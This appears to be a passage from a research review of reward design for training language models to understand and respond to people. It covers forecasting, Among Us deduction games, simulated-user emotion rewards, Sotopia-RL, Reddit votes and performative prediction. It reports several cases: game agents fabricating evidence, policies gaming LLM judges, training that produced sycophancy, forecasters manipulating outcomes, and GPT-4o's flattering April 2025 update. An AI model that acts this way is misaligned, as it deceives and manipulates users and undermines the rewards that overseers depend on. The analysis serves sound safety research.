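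FutureWorld spreads its questions more evenly over subjects, so its share is probably lower. Of five example questions in the paper, one is whether Trump will visit North Korea and another is which words Google will use on an earnings call. The others are about a football match, the price of pigs and the temperature in Dallas.

Even questions about a decision may require little understanding of the person who makes it. A policy can answer the North Korea question quite well by knowing that presidents rarely go there. Almost none of the questions resemble the one about Ruth, which depends on how one person takes another's remark. Forecasting rewards are among the easiest in this field to check, but a policy can earn most of them through knowledge of politics, markets and base rates.

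### Records of choices in experiments

Psychology experiments are closer to social understanding, because researchers design the situation and record what each participant did. The best-known model trained on such records is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues call a foundation model of human cognition (*Centaur*, 2024). *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the team fine-tuned it from Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments. It explains just under 10% of the variation in people's behaviour on some tasks and over 90% on others.

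Centaur's training was supervised. The text of each experiment marks people's choices with special brackets, and the model learns only from the words inside them. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) also used fine-tuning, on a dataset called SocSci210 with 2.9 million responses by 400,491 people. On studies that weren't in the training data, the best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of people's answers than those of the 14-billion-parameter base model. When the researchers trained it on some conditions of a study and tested it on others, the improvement was 71%. The gap suggests that a good part of what the model learned was specific to each study, and the dataset covers only 210 experiments.

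*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur for modelling behaviour without cognition. Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people reach their choices, and the same method would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, whether or not people produced them. This is a strong objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less to someone who only wants to predict people's choices. It matters more if training is meant to make a model understand people in new situations, because a model that has learned only the regularities of 160 experiments may have no basis for predicting what people will do in the next one.

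Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to get explanations as well as predictions. They used a dataset of choices between gambles. In one problem, option A is $27 for certain, and option B is a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. B is worth $31.70 on average, and about 71% of people chose it. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reasons about the problem and predicts the share of people who choose B. The reward is

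$$R = 1 - |\hat p_B - p_B|$$

where $\hat p_B$ is the predicted share and $p_B$ the real one. A prediction of 60% earns 0.89 here. A small extra reward encourages the policy to reason before it answers.

This formula works only because many people faced each problem. Suppose the researchers had scored each prediction against one person's choice, counting B as 1 and A as 0. A policy that predicted 71% would then earn 0.59 on average, and one that predicted 100% would earn 0.71. Training would have pushed the model towards certainty, as a 1-or-0 reward does.

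On 1,462 problems that the policy hadn't trained on, its mean squared error was 0.0148, so its predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. Ordinary supervised training reached 0.0144 and Centaur's version of it 0.0155, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Reinforcement learning also produced written reasoning, but it needed far more computation because the policy wrote 12 responses to every problem, each several hundred tokens long.

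That reasoning may not describe how people choose. The supervised models were equally accurate without writing any. After training, the reasoning mentioned psychological factors and cognitive biases more often, but the model could have learned about these from textbooks. However, when Zhu and colleagues replaced people's choices with those of a program that always picked the option with the higher average value, the reasoning changed to match. So the reward influences what the policy writes, at least in this simple setting.

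Choosing between gambles isn't social either, since nobody else is involved. But Zhu and colleagues' reward could be applied to any experiment in which many people faced the same choice, including experiments about trust or persuasion. The nearest attempt is Ma and colleagues' work on survey answers, which also based the reward on how often people in a group gave each answer.

### Games with hidden roles

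In games, a program can check facts about another person's intentions. In Among Us, most players are crewmates, who have tasks to finish. One is an impostor, who tries to kill the others without being caught. When a player finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The impostor knows every player's role, and the game's software records it.

Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play a text-based social deduction game with four crewmates and one impostor. A reward for winning wasn't enough, because a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win, and the result is very weak evidence of whether a particular message helped. They therefore added two signals, one for listening and one for speaking.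 Both use the probability that each crewmate gives to the real impostor, measured before the discussion and after every message.

Suppose Green is the impostor, Red is dead, and Blue saw Green walk away from the body. The figures below are invented.

| Probability given to Green by | Blue | Purple | Yellow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| After Blue reports what it saw | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
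| After Green accuses Purple | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.55 |

The speaking reward is the change in the sum, so Blue earns 1.80 − 1.20 = 0.60. The sign is reversed for an impostor, so Green earns 0.25 for making Yellow doubt the truth.

The listening signal is a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that a crewmate gives to the real impostor. Yellow's loss is 1.61 at first, 0.69 after Blue's message and 1.39 after Green's. Since the impostor's identity is known, this part is ordinary supervised learning with a log score. It trains Yellow to believe reports like Blue's and to discount accusations like Green's.

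The untrained model won less than 20% of games. With both the listening and speaking rewards, it won about twice as often as with the reward for winning alone. Most of that gain came from the listening reward. Without it, the policy voted for players at random, and the speaking reward added relatively little. When the researchers trained impostors against the crewmates, then crewmates against the new impostors, over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

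The rewards also encouraged behaviour that would be undesirable in an assistant, as crewmates sometimes made up evidence. If Blue had seen nothing but guessed that Green was guilty, Blue would earn the same 0.60 by falsely claiming to have seen the murder, provided the others believed it. The reward depends on whether listeners end up with the right suspect, not on whether what they heard was true. Sarkar and colleagues call this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game.

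In another version, the crewmates learned to say nothing and vote for whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. They won nearly every game this way at first. To prevent the strategy, the researchers kept one crewmate from learning, so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

Skills learned in a game are useful mainly if they carry over to something else. The trained crewmates coped with different room layouts and different numbers of tasks and players, but these were all versions of the same game. *SPIRAL* (2025) claims more broadly that self-play in zero-sum games encourages reasoning. If so, games could be useful training material, but a model that reasons better in general hasn't necessarily learned anything about people.

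Some of what a policy learns from these games would probably also be wrong elsewhere. With four players left, each crewmate knows that one of the other three is the impostor. If a remark is four times as likely to come from an impostor as from an innocent player, it should raise a crewmate's estimate that the speaker is the impostor from 33% to 67%. In an office where one colleague in a hundred acts in bad faith, an equally suspicious remark should raise the estimate of bad faith from 1% to only about 4%. A policy that applied its habits from the game there would treat Ruth's "Fine, do it your way" as a probable deception, when she and Owen both want the report finished.

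To get checkable facts about ordinary life, a developer could apply the forecasting method to smaller events, such as whether Ruth raises her objection again on Thursday or whether Owen changes the layout. With consent, a company's calendars and messages could supply thousands of such questions. The precautions against leaks would be the same as for the news, but a model that spoke to Ruth before Thursday might change the answer. None of the forecasting studies above trained on questions of this kind.

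## Rewards for the reaction a reply produces

A forecaster that talked to Ruth before Thursday's meeting could earn its reward by making its forecast come true. With a reaction reward, influencing Ruth is the aim, because the policy's reward depends on how she responds to what it says.

A policy that correctly predicts that Ruth will stay annoyed gets full marks under a prediction reward, but under a reaction reward it might get marks only if she feels better. A reaction reward therefore trains what Riemer and colleagues call functional theory of mind, since the policy has to act well and not just predict well. An accurate belief about Ruth will often help, but the reward doesn't require one. If praise cheers up nearly everyone, a policy can usually earn the reward by praising everyone, without ever working out what Ruth wanted.

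Old transcripts can't supply the reward directly, because nobody in them reacted to what the policy just wrote. Asking people for their reactions is also impractical, because training takes so many conversations. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, used 12,800 to train each version of a small model. Researchers therefore either have a language model play the person or train a reward model to predict the reaction.

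### A simulated user's feelings

In *RLVER*, short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards", Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make simulated users feel better. They presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The simulated users come from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot-testing method from many of the same researchers at the Chinese company Tencent.

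Each simulated user has a character, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. A simulated Ruth might be a careful analyst who has just argued with Owen and wants a heart-to-heart talk. Her hidden intention might be to hear that the argument wasn't her fault. She can hint at this but must not say it outright, and the policy sees only her messages. Each turn of the conversation then goes as follows:

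1. The policy replies to Ruth.
2. The simulator reasons about what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits her hidden intention, and what she would think and feel.
3. It changes her emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction.
4. It writes her next message in a tone that suits the new score. At 100 she says thank you and goodbye, and if the score gets very low she breaks off the conversation.

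The reward for the whole conversation is the final emotion score $e_T$ divided by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

Suppose Ruth's score starts at 50. The policy's first reply, that Owen should have heard her out, raises it by 8. Its second, a question about whether he had a point about the charts, lowers it by 6. Its third, an apology and a question about how she is feeling, raises it by 9. Her final score is 61, so the reward is 0.61. If her hidden intention had been to reflect on her own part in the argument, the question about the charts might have raised her score.

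Wang and colleagues wrote 500 training scenarios covering eight hidden intentions. Half of the simulated users want agreement, empathy, praise or someone to listen. The other half want advice, an analysis of the problem or of other people's motives, or help with reflecting on themselves. DeepSeek-V3 played all the users. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the policy, using PPO and GRPO. With each algorithm, they trained one version that had to write its reasoning before every reply and another that replied directly.

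### Written reasoning and harder users

The main test, the Sentient Benchmark, has 100 new scenarios of the same kinds. A second test uses simulated users who just want to chat, for example about a shared interest.

| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Conversations ending at 100 | Conversations ending below 10 | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
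| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 32% | 14% | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best of the trained models nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of mid-2025, on emotional support, and its scores on mathematics and code barely changed after training. It beat o3 by more than 16 points on the main test but did much worse than o3 on small talk. Much of what it learned therefore seems specific to the kind of conversation it trained on.

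Reasoning helped with both algorithms, but much more with PPO. According to Wang and colleagues, the models without reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you". An LLM judge rated the PPO model with reasoning highest on insight and depth of empathy, and the PPO model without it highest on practical suggestions. It is less clear which algorithm is better. With reasoning, PPO scored higher than GRPO across all 100 test scenarios, but GRPO scored higher, 83.8 to 79.7, on a sample of 30 that the researchers tracked during training.

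The researchers also built harder simulated users, who do not state their intentions and respond well only to replies that address those intentions. Supportive replies raised the emotion score 52.4% of the time with the ordinary users and 33.1% of the time with the harder ones. The table shows the results of PPO training with each kind.

| Training | Tested with ordinary users | Tested with harder users |
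|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, with reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harder users, with reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary users, direct replies | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder users, direct replies | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with harder users produced worse models, even on the harder test. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model seldom writes a reply that such users like, so it gets little positive feedback to learn from. A policy has the same difficulty with maths problems it almost never solves.

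Wang and colleagues say that the easier users may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't match their goals. During training, praise and empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare, although half of the users wanted help with thinking something through. The researchers interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. It could also mean that the policy had learned a way of talking that pleases almost any of these users. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) similarly argues that simulated help-seekers across the field often disclose their troubles clearly and accept support within a few turns, which makes support systems look better than they are.

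### Whether the emotion score is verifiable

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for calling their reward verifiable. They describe each change in the score as deterministic, because the simulator derives it by fixed steps from the user's character, goal and conversation so far. The simulator also records the thoughts behind each change, so a developer can inspect why a reply scored well. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number and doesn't allow this. The variety of users should make it harder for a policy to exploit any one preference. Finally, the policy did not raise its scores simply by writing longer replies.

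These are real advantages, but the fixed steps are instructions to a language model, and no rule determines whether a reply is worth 8 points to Ruth or 3. Turning off random sampling would make DeepSeek-V3's answers more repeatable, but the same is true of any LLM judge. The emotion score can have only one of the four properties of a maths reward, repeatability, and it tracks DeepSeek-V3's representation of a person.

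*Sentient Agent as a Judge* supports its emotion scores by reporting a correlation of 0.82 with ratings on a short version of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological questionnaire that counselling clients use to rate how well a helper understands and respects them. In this test, DeepSeek-V3 took the place of the clients. It played the users, then read their simulated thoughts and rated how well those thoughts fitted 12 statements from the questionnaire. Since the simulator writes the thoughts in the same step that changes the score, a high correlation mainly shows that its scores are consistent with its own explanations.

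The main evaluation has the same weakness as Sun and colleagues' tests, because DeepSeek-V3 gave the rewards in training and also simulates the users in the Sentient Benchmark. The 2025 paper measures empathy only with simulated users and LLM judges, so the policy may have learned only to get high scores from DeepSeek-V3.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* partly checks this by training the same 7B model on various mixtures of the same 500 characters, with a different model, Qwen3.6, playing the users. On EQ-Bench 3, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the untrained model scored 50.3 and 15 trained ones scored between 48 and 58, while repeated runs of the same training differed by about 4 points. Any gains were far smaller than the rise from 13.3 to 79.2. However, this training was short and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so it may have taught the model less than Wang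 and colleagues' training did.

The same researchers asked Qwen3.6 to rate whole conversations without seeing the user's profile or emotion score. These ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotion scores, so the elaborate simulation gave mostly the same results as a judge that only read the transcript. When more of the simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, training made the model more willing to say this to everyone, including people who were at fault, which is a form of sycophancy.

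Other researchers who train models for empathy don't describe the task as verifiable. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because there is no single correct way to reply. *Echo-N1* (2025) also treats companionship as non-verifiable and trains reward models to score empathy and human-like style. RLVER's score is easier to inspect than the scores in these papers, but it is no more a matter of fact.

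### Dividing a score among remarks

If Ruth's conversation above gets a higher reward than the others in its GRPO group, training reinforces every reply in it, including the reply that asked about the charts and lowered her score by 6. The error should average out over many conversations, but learning this way is slow.

One remedy is to reward each reply for the change it causes in the user. *EIBench* (2026) does this with a simulator that, after every reply, updates how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage. A reply gets extra credit if the user becomes calmer or more open, whatever happens later. But the immediate reaction can be misleading. For example, the question about the charts might annoy Ruth at first but still lead her to a compromise with Owen.

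*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides up the credit after the conversation ends. It uses Sotopia, an environment in which two characters with private goals negotiate, persuade or cooperate. An LLM judge scores how far each character achieved its goal, along with six other dimensions, including the relationship between the characters, what they learned, and whether they kept their secrets.

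Yu and colleagues argue that such conversations need finer rewards than mathematics does. As with forecasts, success doesn't require sound steps: a negotiator can get a good deal partly through a misleading claim, or in spite of a clumsy one. Some remarks also matter only indirectly, by building trust or keeping the other person talking. The method has five steps:

1. Copies of a GPT model converse with each other, and a judge scores the outcome.
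2. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and gives each remark a share of the credit, $\mathcal{A}$, between 0 and 1. The remark's reward is this share multiplied by the final score $G$, so $r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$, where $a_t$ is the remark and $\tau$ the whole conversation.
3. GPT-4o does the same for other dimensions. The researchers rescale each dimension to run from 0 to 1 and average three of them: goal, relationship and knowledge.
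4. A 7-billion-parameter reward model learns to predict this average from the remark and what came before it.
5. The policy, another 7B model, first imitates the GPT conversations. It then trains with GRPO by writing several possible remarks at one point in a conversation, which the reward model scores.

Suppose Owen wants Ruth to accept his layout, and the judge gives him 8 out of 10 for achieving it. GPT-4o might divide the credit for three of his remarks like this, with invented numbers and the goal column rescaled by dividing by 10:

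| Owen's remark | Share of credit for the goal | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you need the first page to show?" | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| "Mine's better, and the boss agrees." | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| "Let's put your summary at the top of my layout." | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The offer that closes the deal would earn twice as much as the question that made it possible if the reward covered only the goal, but the question earns slightly more when the reward covers all three dimensions.

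The rescaling subtracts the lowest reward in a dimension and divides by the range, but the paper doesn't specify which remarks the range covers. If it covers only the remarks in one conversation, the final score $G$ cancels out, and the best remark in a disastrous negotiation gets the same reward as the best remark in a successful one. The range has to cover many conversations for the outcome to affect the reward.

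### What Sotopia-RL's gains depend on

Yu and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the credit and several dimensions on the 14 hardest Sotopia scenarios. GPT-4o scored the results out of 10. In these tests, the other character was a model trained only to imitate GPT conversations.

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Goal reward, full final score for every remark | 5.61 |
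| Goal reward, full final score for one remark only | 6.64 |
| Goal reward, final score split into shares that add up to it | 6.74 |
| Goal reward, each remark credited independently | 7.21 |
| Relationship reward, each remark credited independently | 7.24 |
| Knowledge reward, each remark credited independently | 6.93 |
| All three rewards, each remark credited independently | 7.81 |

The first three ways of using the goal reward left the model no better than imitation had. Giving every remark the full score did the most harm, probably because the reward model has to predict the outcome of a whole conversation from one remark, and its predictions barely distinguish good remarks from bad ones. Splitting a fixed total among the remarks lowers a remark's score just because the conversation contains other good ones.

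Hindsight mattered as much as the method of dividing credit. The trained model scored 6.69 when the LLM assigned credit using only the conversation up to each remark, compared with 7.81 when the LLM could see how the conversation turned out. Using a very capable LLM to assign credit was less important, since weaker models produced labels that correlated above 0.7 with one another's and with GPT-4o's.

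Oddly, the relationship reward raised the goal score as much as the goal reward did. In Sotopia, getting on with the other character may be a good way to get what one wants. The judge may also give pleasant conversations higher scores on every dimension. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that the dimensions capture different aspects of a conversation, and that combining them stops the policy from overfitting to any one. The combined reward slowed training, which is consistent with their explanation.

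Yu and colleagues' policy scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios with GPT-4o as its partner, while GPT-4o itself scored 6.97 with the same partner. The score depends on the partner, as the policy scored 7.81 when paired with the imitation model. On the full set of 90 scenarios, it scored 8.31, slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.42. A rival method called AMPO reached 7.50 on the hard set, but its model wrote more than 640 tokens per remark, including its reasoning, while Yu and colleagues' policy writes no reasoning.

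Yu and colleagues looked for reward hacking more thoroughly than Wang and colleagues did. The policy kept its advantage with five different partners and five different LLM judges. They also had people score the conversations:

| Model | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| All three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

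People ranked the three models in the same order as GPT-4o, which the researchers present as evidence against reward hacking. But people's scores showed smaller gains. The two extra rewards raised the goal score by 0.60 when GPT-4o did the scoring and by only 0.09 when people did. The improvement over Sotopia-π was 0.97 by GPT-4o's scores and 0.48 by people's. So roughly half of the total improvement, and most of what the extra rewards added, may come from things that raise GPT-4o's scores but not people's.

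The combined reward also leaves out four of Sotopia's seven dimensions, including obeying social rules and keeping secrets, which got worse under ordinary GRPO in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

### Reddit votes

Reddit users vote comments up or down, so real people have already reacted to a very large number of replies. Scott and Roberts (2026) used these votes to train a reward model in *KARMA*. They collected about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. For example, a reply to a comment with a score of 50 needed a score of at least 20.

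Comparing a reply's score with its parent's adjusts for the size of the community, but the label is crude. Reddit automatically gives each new comment one point, so a reply that nobody voted on counts as rewarding if its parent has only one or two points. Even a very good reply to a comment with 5,000 points usually won't count as rewarding.

The 1-billion-parameter reward model takes the original post, the parent comment, other replies to that comment and the new reply, and estimates the probability that the new reply is rewarding. Given one rewarding comment and one unrewarding one, it ranks them correctly about 75% of the time. Scott and Roberts used this probability as the reward in PPO training of six models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In one condition the policies trained on Reddit threads, and in the other they trained on ordinary chat requests, with no Reddit text.

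The benefits were small. The researchers hoped to teach models to "read the room" and tested this with humour recognition and sentiment classification. After training on ordinary chat, humour scores rose in all six models, but the largest gain was from 0.512 to 0.528, which is still close to guessing if the test has equal numbers of jokes and non-jokes. Sentiment scores rose in five of the six models, with the largest gain from 0.376 to 0.429.

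After training on ordinary chat, all six models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions. Scott and Roberts conclude that votes themselves favour appealing replies over accurate ones. They describe the loss as consistent across all conditions, but in their results the three Pythia models improved after training on Reddit threads. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, so the models probably hadn't just forgotten facts.

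### Why the better predictor trained worse models

Scott and Roberts also built a second reward model, which knew which community a comment came from and when its author posted it. This model predicted votes better, ranking pairs correctly 77% of the time. They then used it to train two 1-billion-parameter models:

| Measure | Falcon: untrained | Text only | With community and time | Pythia: untrained | Text only | With community and time |
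|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Stereotyping (lower is better) | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.300 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

For Falcon, the better predictor gave worse results on every measure. Scott and Roberts attribute this to shortcut learning. Community and time of posting strongly predict how many votes a comment will get, so a reward model can rely on them and give less weight to whether the reply suits the conversation.

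The way training uses the reward makes this explanation more plausible. Suppose 60% of replies count as rewarding in a busy joke forum and 30% in a quiet technical one. Knowing the forum makes predictions across Reddit more accurate. But the forum and time are the same for every reply a policy might write to a post, so they do little to show which of two replies is better, the comparison that matters for training. A reward model that relies on them could predict votes better overall and still rank replies to the same post worse. Scott and Roberts could test this by comparing how well the two reward models rank replies to the same comment.

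The second reward model may also have been scoring inputs unlike those it was trained on. Ordinary chat requests don't come from a Reddit community, and the paper doesn't explain what the researchers entered in the community field during training. The scores might therefore have been partly arbitrary.

The effect may instead be mostly chance. Pythia's results are mixed, with better scores for toxicity and sycophancy under the second reward model. That toxicity score is below zero, unlike the others in the paper, so it may be a misprint. Results from two small models are not enough to establish that better prediction does harm, but they do show that accuracy on held-out votes is not a reliable way to pick the better reward.

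### Realism and resistance to gaming

KARMA starts from the most realistic reactions of the three, because people voted on real comments for their own reasons. But the voters were onlookers, so if Ruth posted about her argument with Owen, the most popular reply might be a joke at her expense. Nobody voted on the replies that the policies wrote in training, and a small model estimated their rewards instead. In RLVER, the simulated Ruth is the person the policy is talking to, and she responds to what it wrote over a whole conversation, but the process includes no human reactions. Sotopia-RL also relies on language models for its rewards, but those rewards depend less on how a character feels than on whether someone achieved a goal, which a reader can partly check against the transcript.

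KARMA's reward is probably the easiest to game. Its reward model misclassifies 29% of comments even when they come from the same source as its training data, and a policy can move towards text unlike anything on Reddit. Scott and Roberts suspect that their 8-billion-parameter Llama model exploited the reward, because its results were unusual and the reward model was also a Llama. Their penalty for drifting from the original model may have limited both the damage and the gains.

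RLVER's simulator should be harder to exploit, because it reads each reply in context and can end the conversation. But if a policy had learned to exploit it, Wang and colleagues' tests would probably have missed this, because the same model played the users in both training and testing. Sotopia-RL has the best evidence that its gains are real, because they persisted with other partners and judges, and were still about half as large with human raters.

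Rewards from real users would be the most realistic, but models could still game them. A real Ruth may also feel better when a model tells her that the argument was all Owen's fault, whether or not it was.

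## Predicting people and influencing them

A model that earns its reward from Ruth's approval has a reason to tell her that the argument was all Owen's fault. A model that earns it by predicting what she will say seems to have no such reason. The argument that prediction rewards are safer goes like this:

1. A prediction reward pays the policy only for being right about a person.
2. The right answer is settled before the policy makes its prediction.
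3. So the policy gains nothing by changing the person.

The first premise requires a reward that measures accuracy well, and an LLM judge comparing two replies may not do that. The second premise is true of only some prediction rewards.

Suppose a developer hides something Owen said on Tuesday and has the policy predict it. If GRPO samples eight predictions, it compares all eight with the same words. Because Owen has already spoken, nothing the policy writes can make his words easier to predict.

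Suppose that on Wednesday the policy forecasts whether Ruth will raise her objection at Thursday's meeting, and Ruth reads the forecast. She might object because it reminded her that the matter was still open, or keep quiet to prove it wrong. Either way, the answer wasn't settled when the policy made its forecast. The forecast could also change the outcome without Ruth reading it, if her manager reads it and takes the report off the agenda.

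The usual theory of proper scoring rules doesn't cover this second case. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. This makes the loan harder to repay and raises the risk of default.

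A proper score can reward a policy for this kind of influence. Suppose a confident forecast makes Ruth more likely to object. If the policy says 60%, the chance that she objects is 60%, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise the chance by 4 points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write such a relationship as

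$$f(p) = p^* + \alpha(p - p^*)$$

where $p$ is the forecast, $f(p)$ the true chance once people have seen it, and $\alpha$ the strength of the influence. Here $p^*$ is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is 0.4. The table splits the expected Brier loss into squared error and remaining uncertainty, as in the earlier proof that the score is proper.

| Forecast Ruth reads | Chance that she then objects | Squared error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
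|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.240 |

Only the 60% forecast matches the chance it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a fixed point. But the 80% forecast has the lowest loss, because the policy can now also reduce the uncertainty by making Ruth more predictable. As the forecast rises from 60% to 80%, the drop in uncertainty lowers the loss more than the growing error raises it.

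The size of the effect varies a lot. If 10 extra points in the forecast moved Ruth by only 1 point, the best forecast would be about 61%, which is nearly honest. If the honest forecast were 70% and 10 extra points moved her by 4, as before, the best forecast would be 100%.

Changing the scoring formula only partly helps. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score there are situations in which the only honest forecast isn't the best one. For yes-or-no questions, a developer who knows a limit on the policy's influence can design a score whose best forecast is as close to honest as desired. However, such a score makes accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, so a policy trained on it might forecast badly where accuracy counts for little. When a question has three or more possible outcomes, such as whether Ruth will be annoyed, indifferent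 or pleased, no proper score can guarantee forecasts that are arbitrarily close to honest.

Honest forecasts can also do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because each makes the chance of a run equal to the forecast. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score does not favor the forecast that makes a run less likely. The forecast with the lowest expected loss, 0.054, is a dishonest 100%, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6%.

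### When training rewards influence

Whether a policy learns to exploit its influence depends on how the developer collects the outcomes. Suppose the developer shows a forecast of 80% to many people in Ruth's position, 68% of them object, and the developer retrains the policy on those outcomes. The policy can't earn reward by changing outcomes that are already recorded, so it learns to forecast 68%. When new people see that forecast, 63% object, and further rounds of retraining bring the forecast down towards the honest 60%.

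Perdomo and colleagues call the end point of this process performatively stable, and prove that retraining reaches it if the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence is limited. A stable outcome isn't necessarily good, though. In the bank example, retraining would settle at 10% if the first forecast were just below 60%, and at 90% if it were just above.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when a model strongly influences what it predicts. Hardt assumes that at least a small part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. Ruth's temperament might be such a part. It is harder to identify one in an opinion she forms while talking to the model.

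The incentive to influence people appears when every sampled forecast has its own outcome. Suppose eight people each read a different forecast, and GRPO scores each forecast by what its reader did. Forecasts that made their readers more predictable will tend to score better, and training will reinforce them. The forecasting experiments described earlier instead scored all the forecasts for a question against a single outcome. Training a policy on live conversations, with a reward for predicting each user's next message, would create the incentive. The policy could increase its reward by asking questions with obvious answers, or by steering people towards topics on which they all say much the same thing.

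### Scoring only hidden forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have an AI predict worlds that it cannot influence. For predictions about people, this means scoring a prediction only if neither the person it is about nor anyone who might act on it will see it. Predictions about past conversations meet this condition automatically. For future events, a developer could withhold a random fifth of the forecasts, score only those, and let people read the rest. The policy shouldn't be able to tell which forecasts will be withheld, because if it could, it would have no incentive to make the others accurate.

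Hidden scoring would also remove a penalty on useful warnings. If the policy forecasts that Ruth will probably resign, and her manager reads this and fixes the problem, the forecast turns out wrong because the manager acted on it. An ordinary score would count that against the policy.

One drawback is that the forecasts people read predict what would happen if nobody read them. Suppose Ruth has a 50% chance of objecting if she sees no forecast, so the policy learns to predict 50%. With the numbers used above, showing her that forecast raises the chance to 56%. The withheld forecasts also help nobody, which is a serious problem if they contain warnings.

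The largest drawback of hiding predictions from Ruth is that the policy learns nothing about how its own words affect her. Hidden predictions can train an assistant to understand her but not to respond to her well, because its responses will affect her.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, offers an alternative to hiding forecasts: he adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate. But an assistant's reply to Ruth usually isn't a yes-or-no forecast, and a developer who wants to train good replies still needs some measure of how they affect her.

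### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI began to include whether users liked a reply among the measures used to train GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

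OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. For the update discussed there, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

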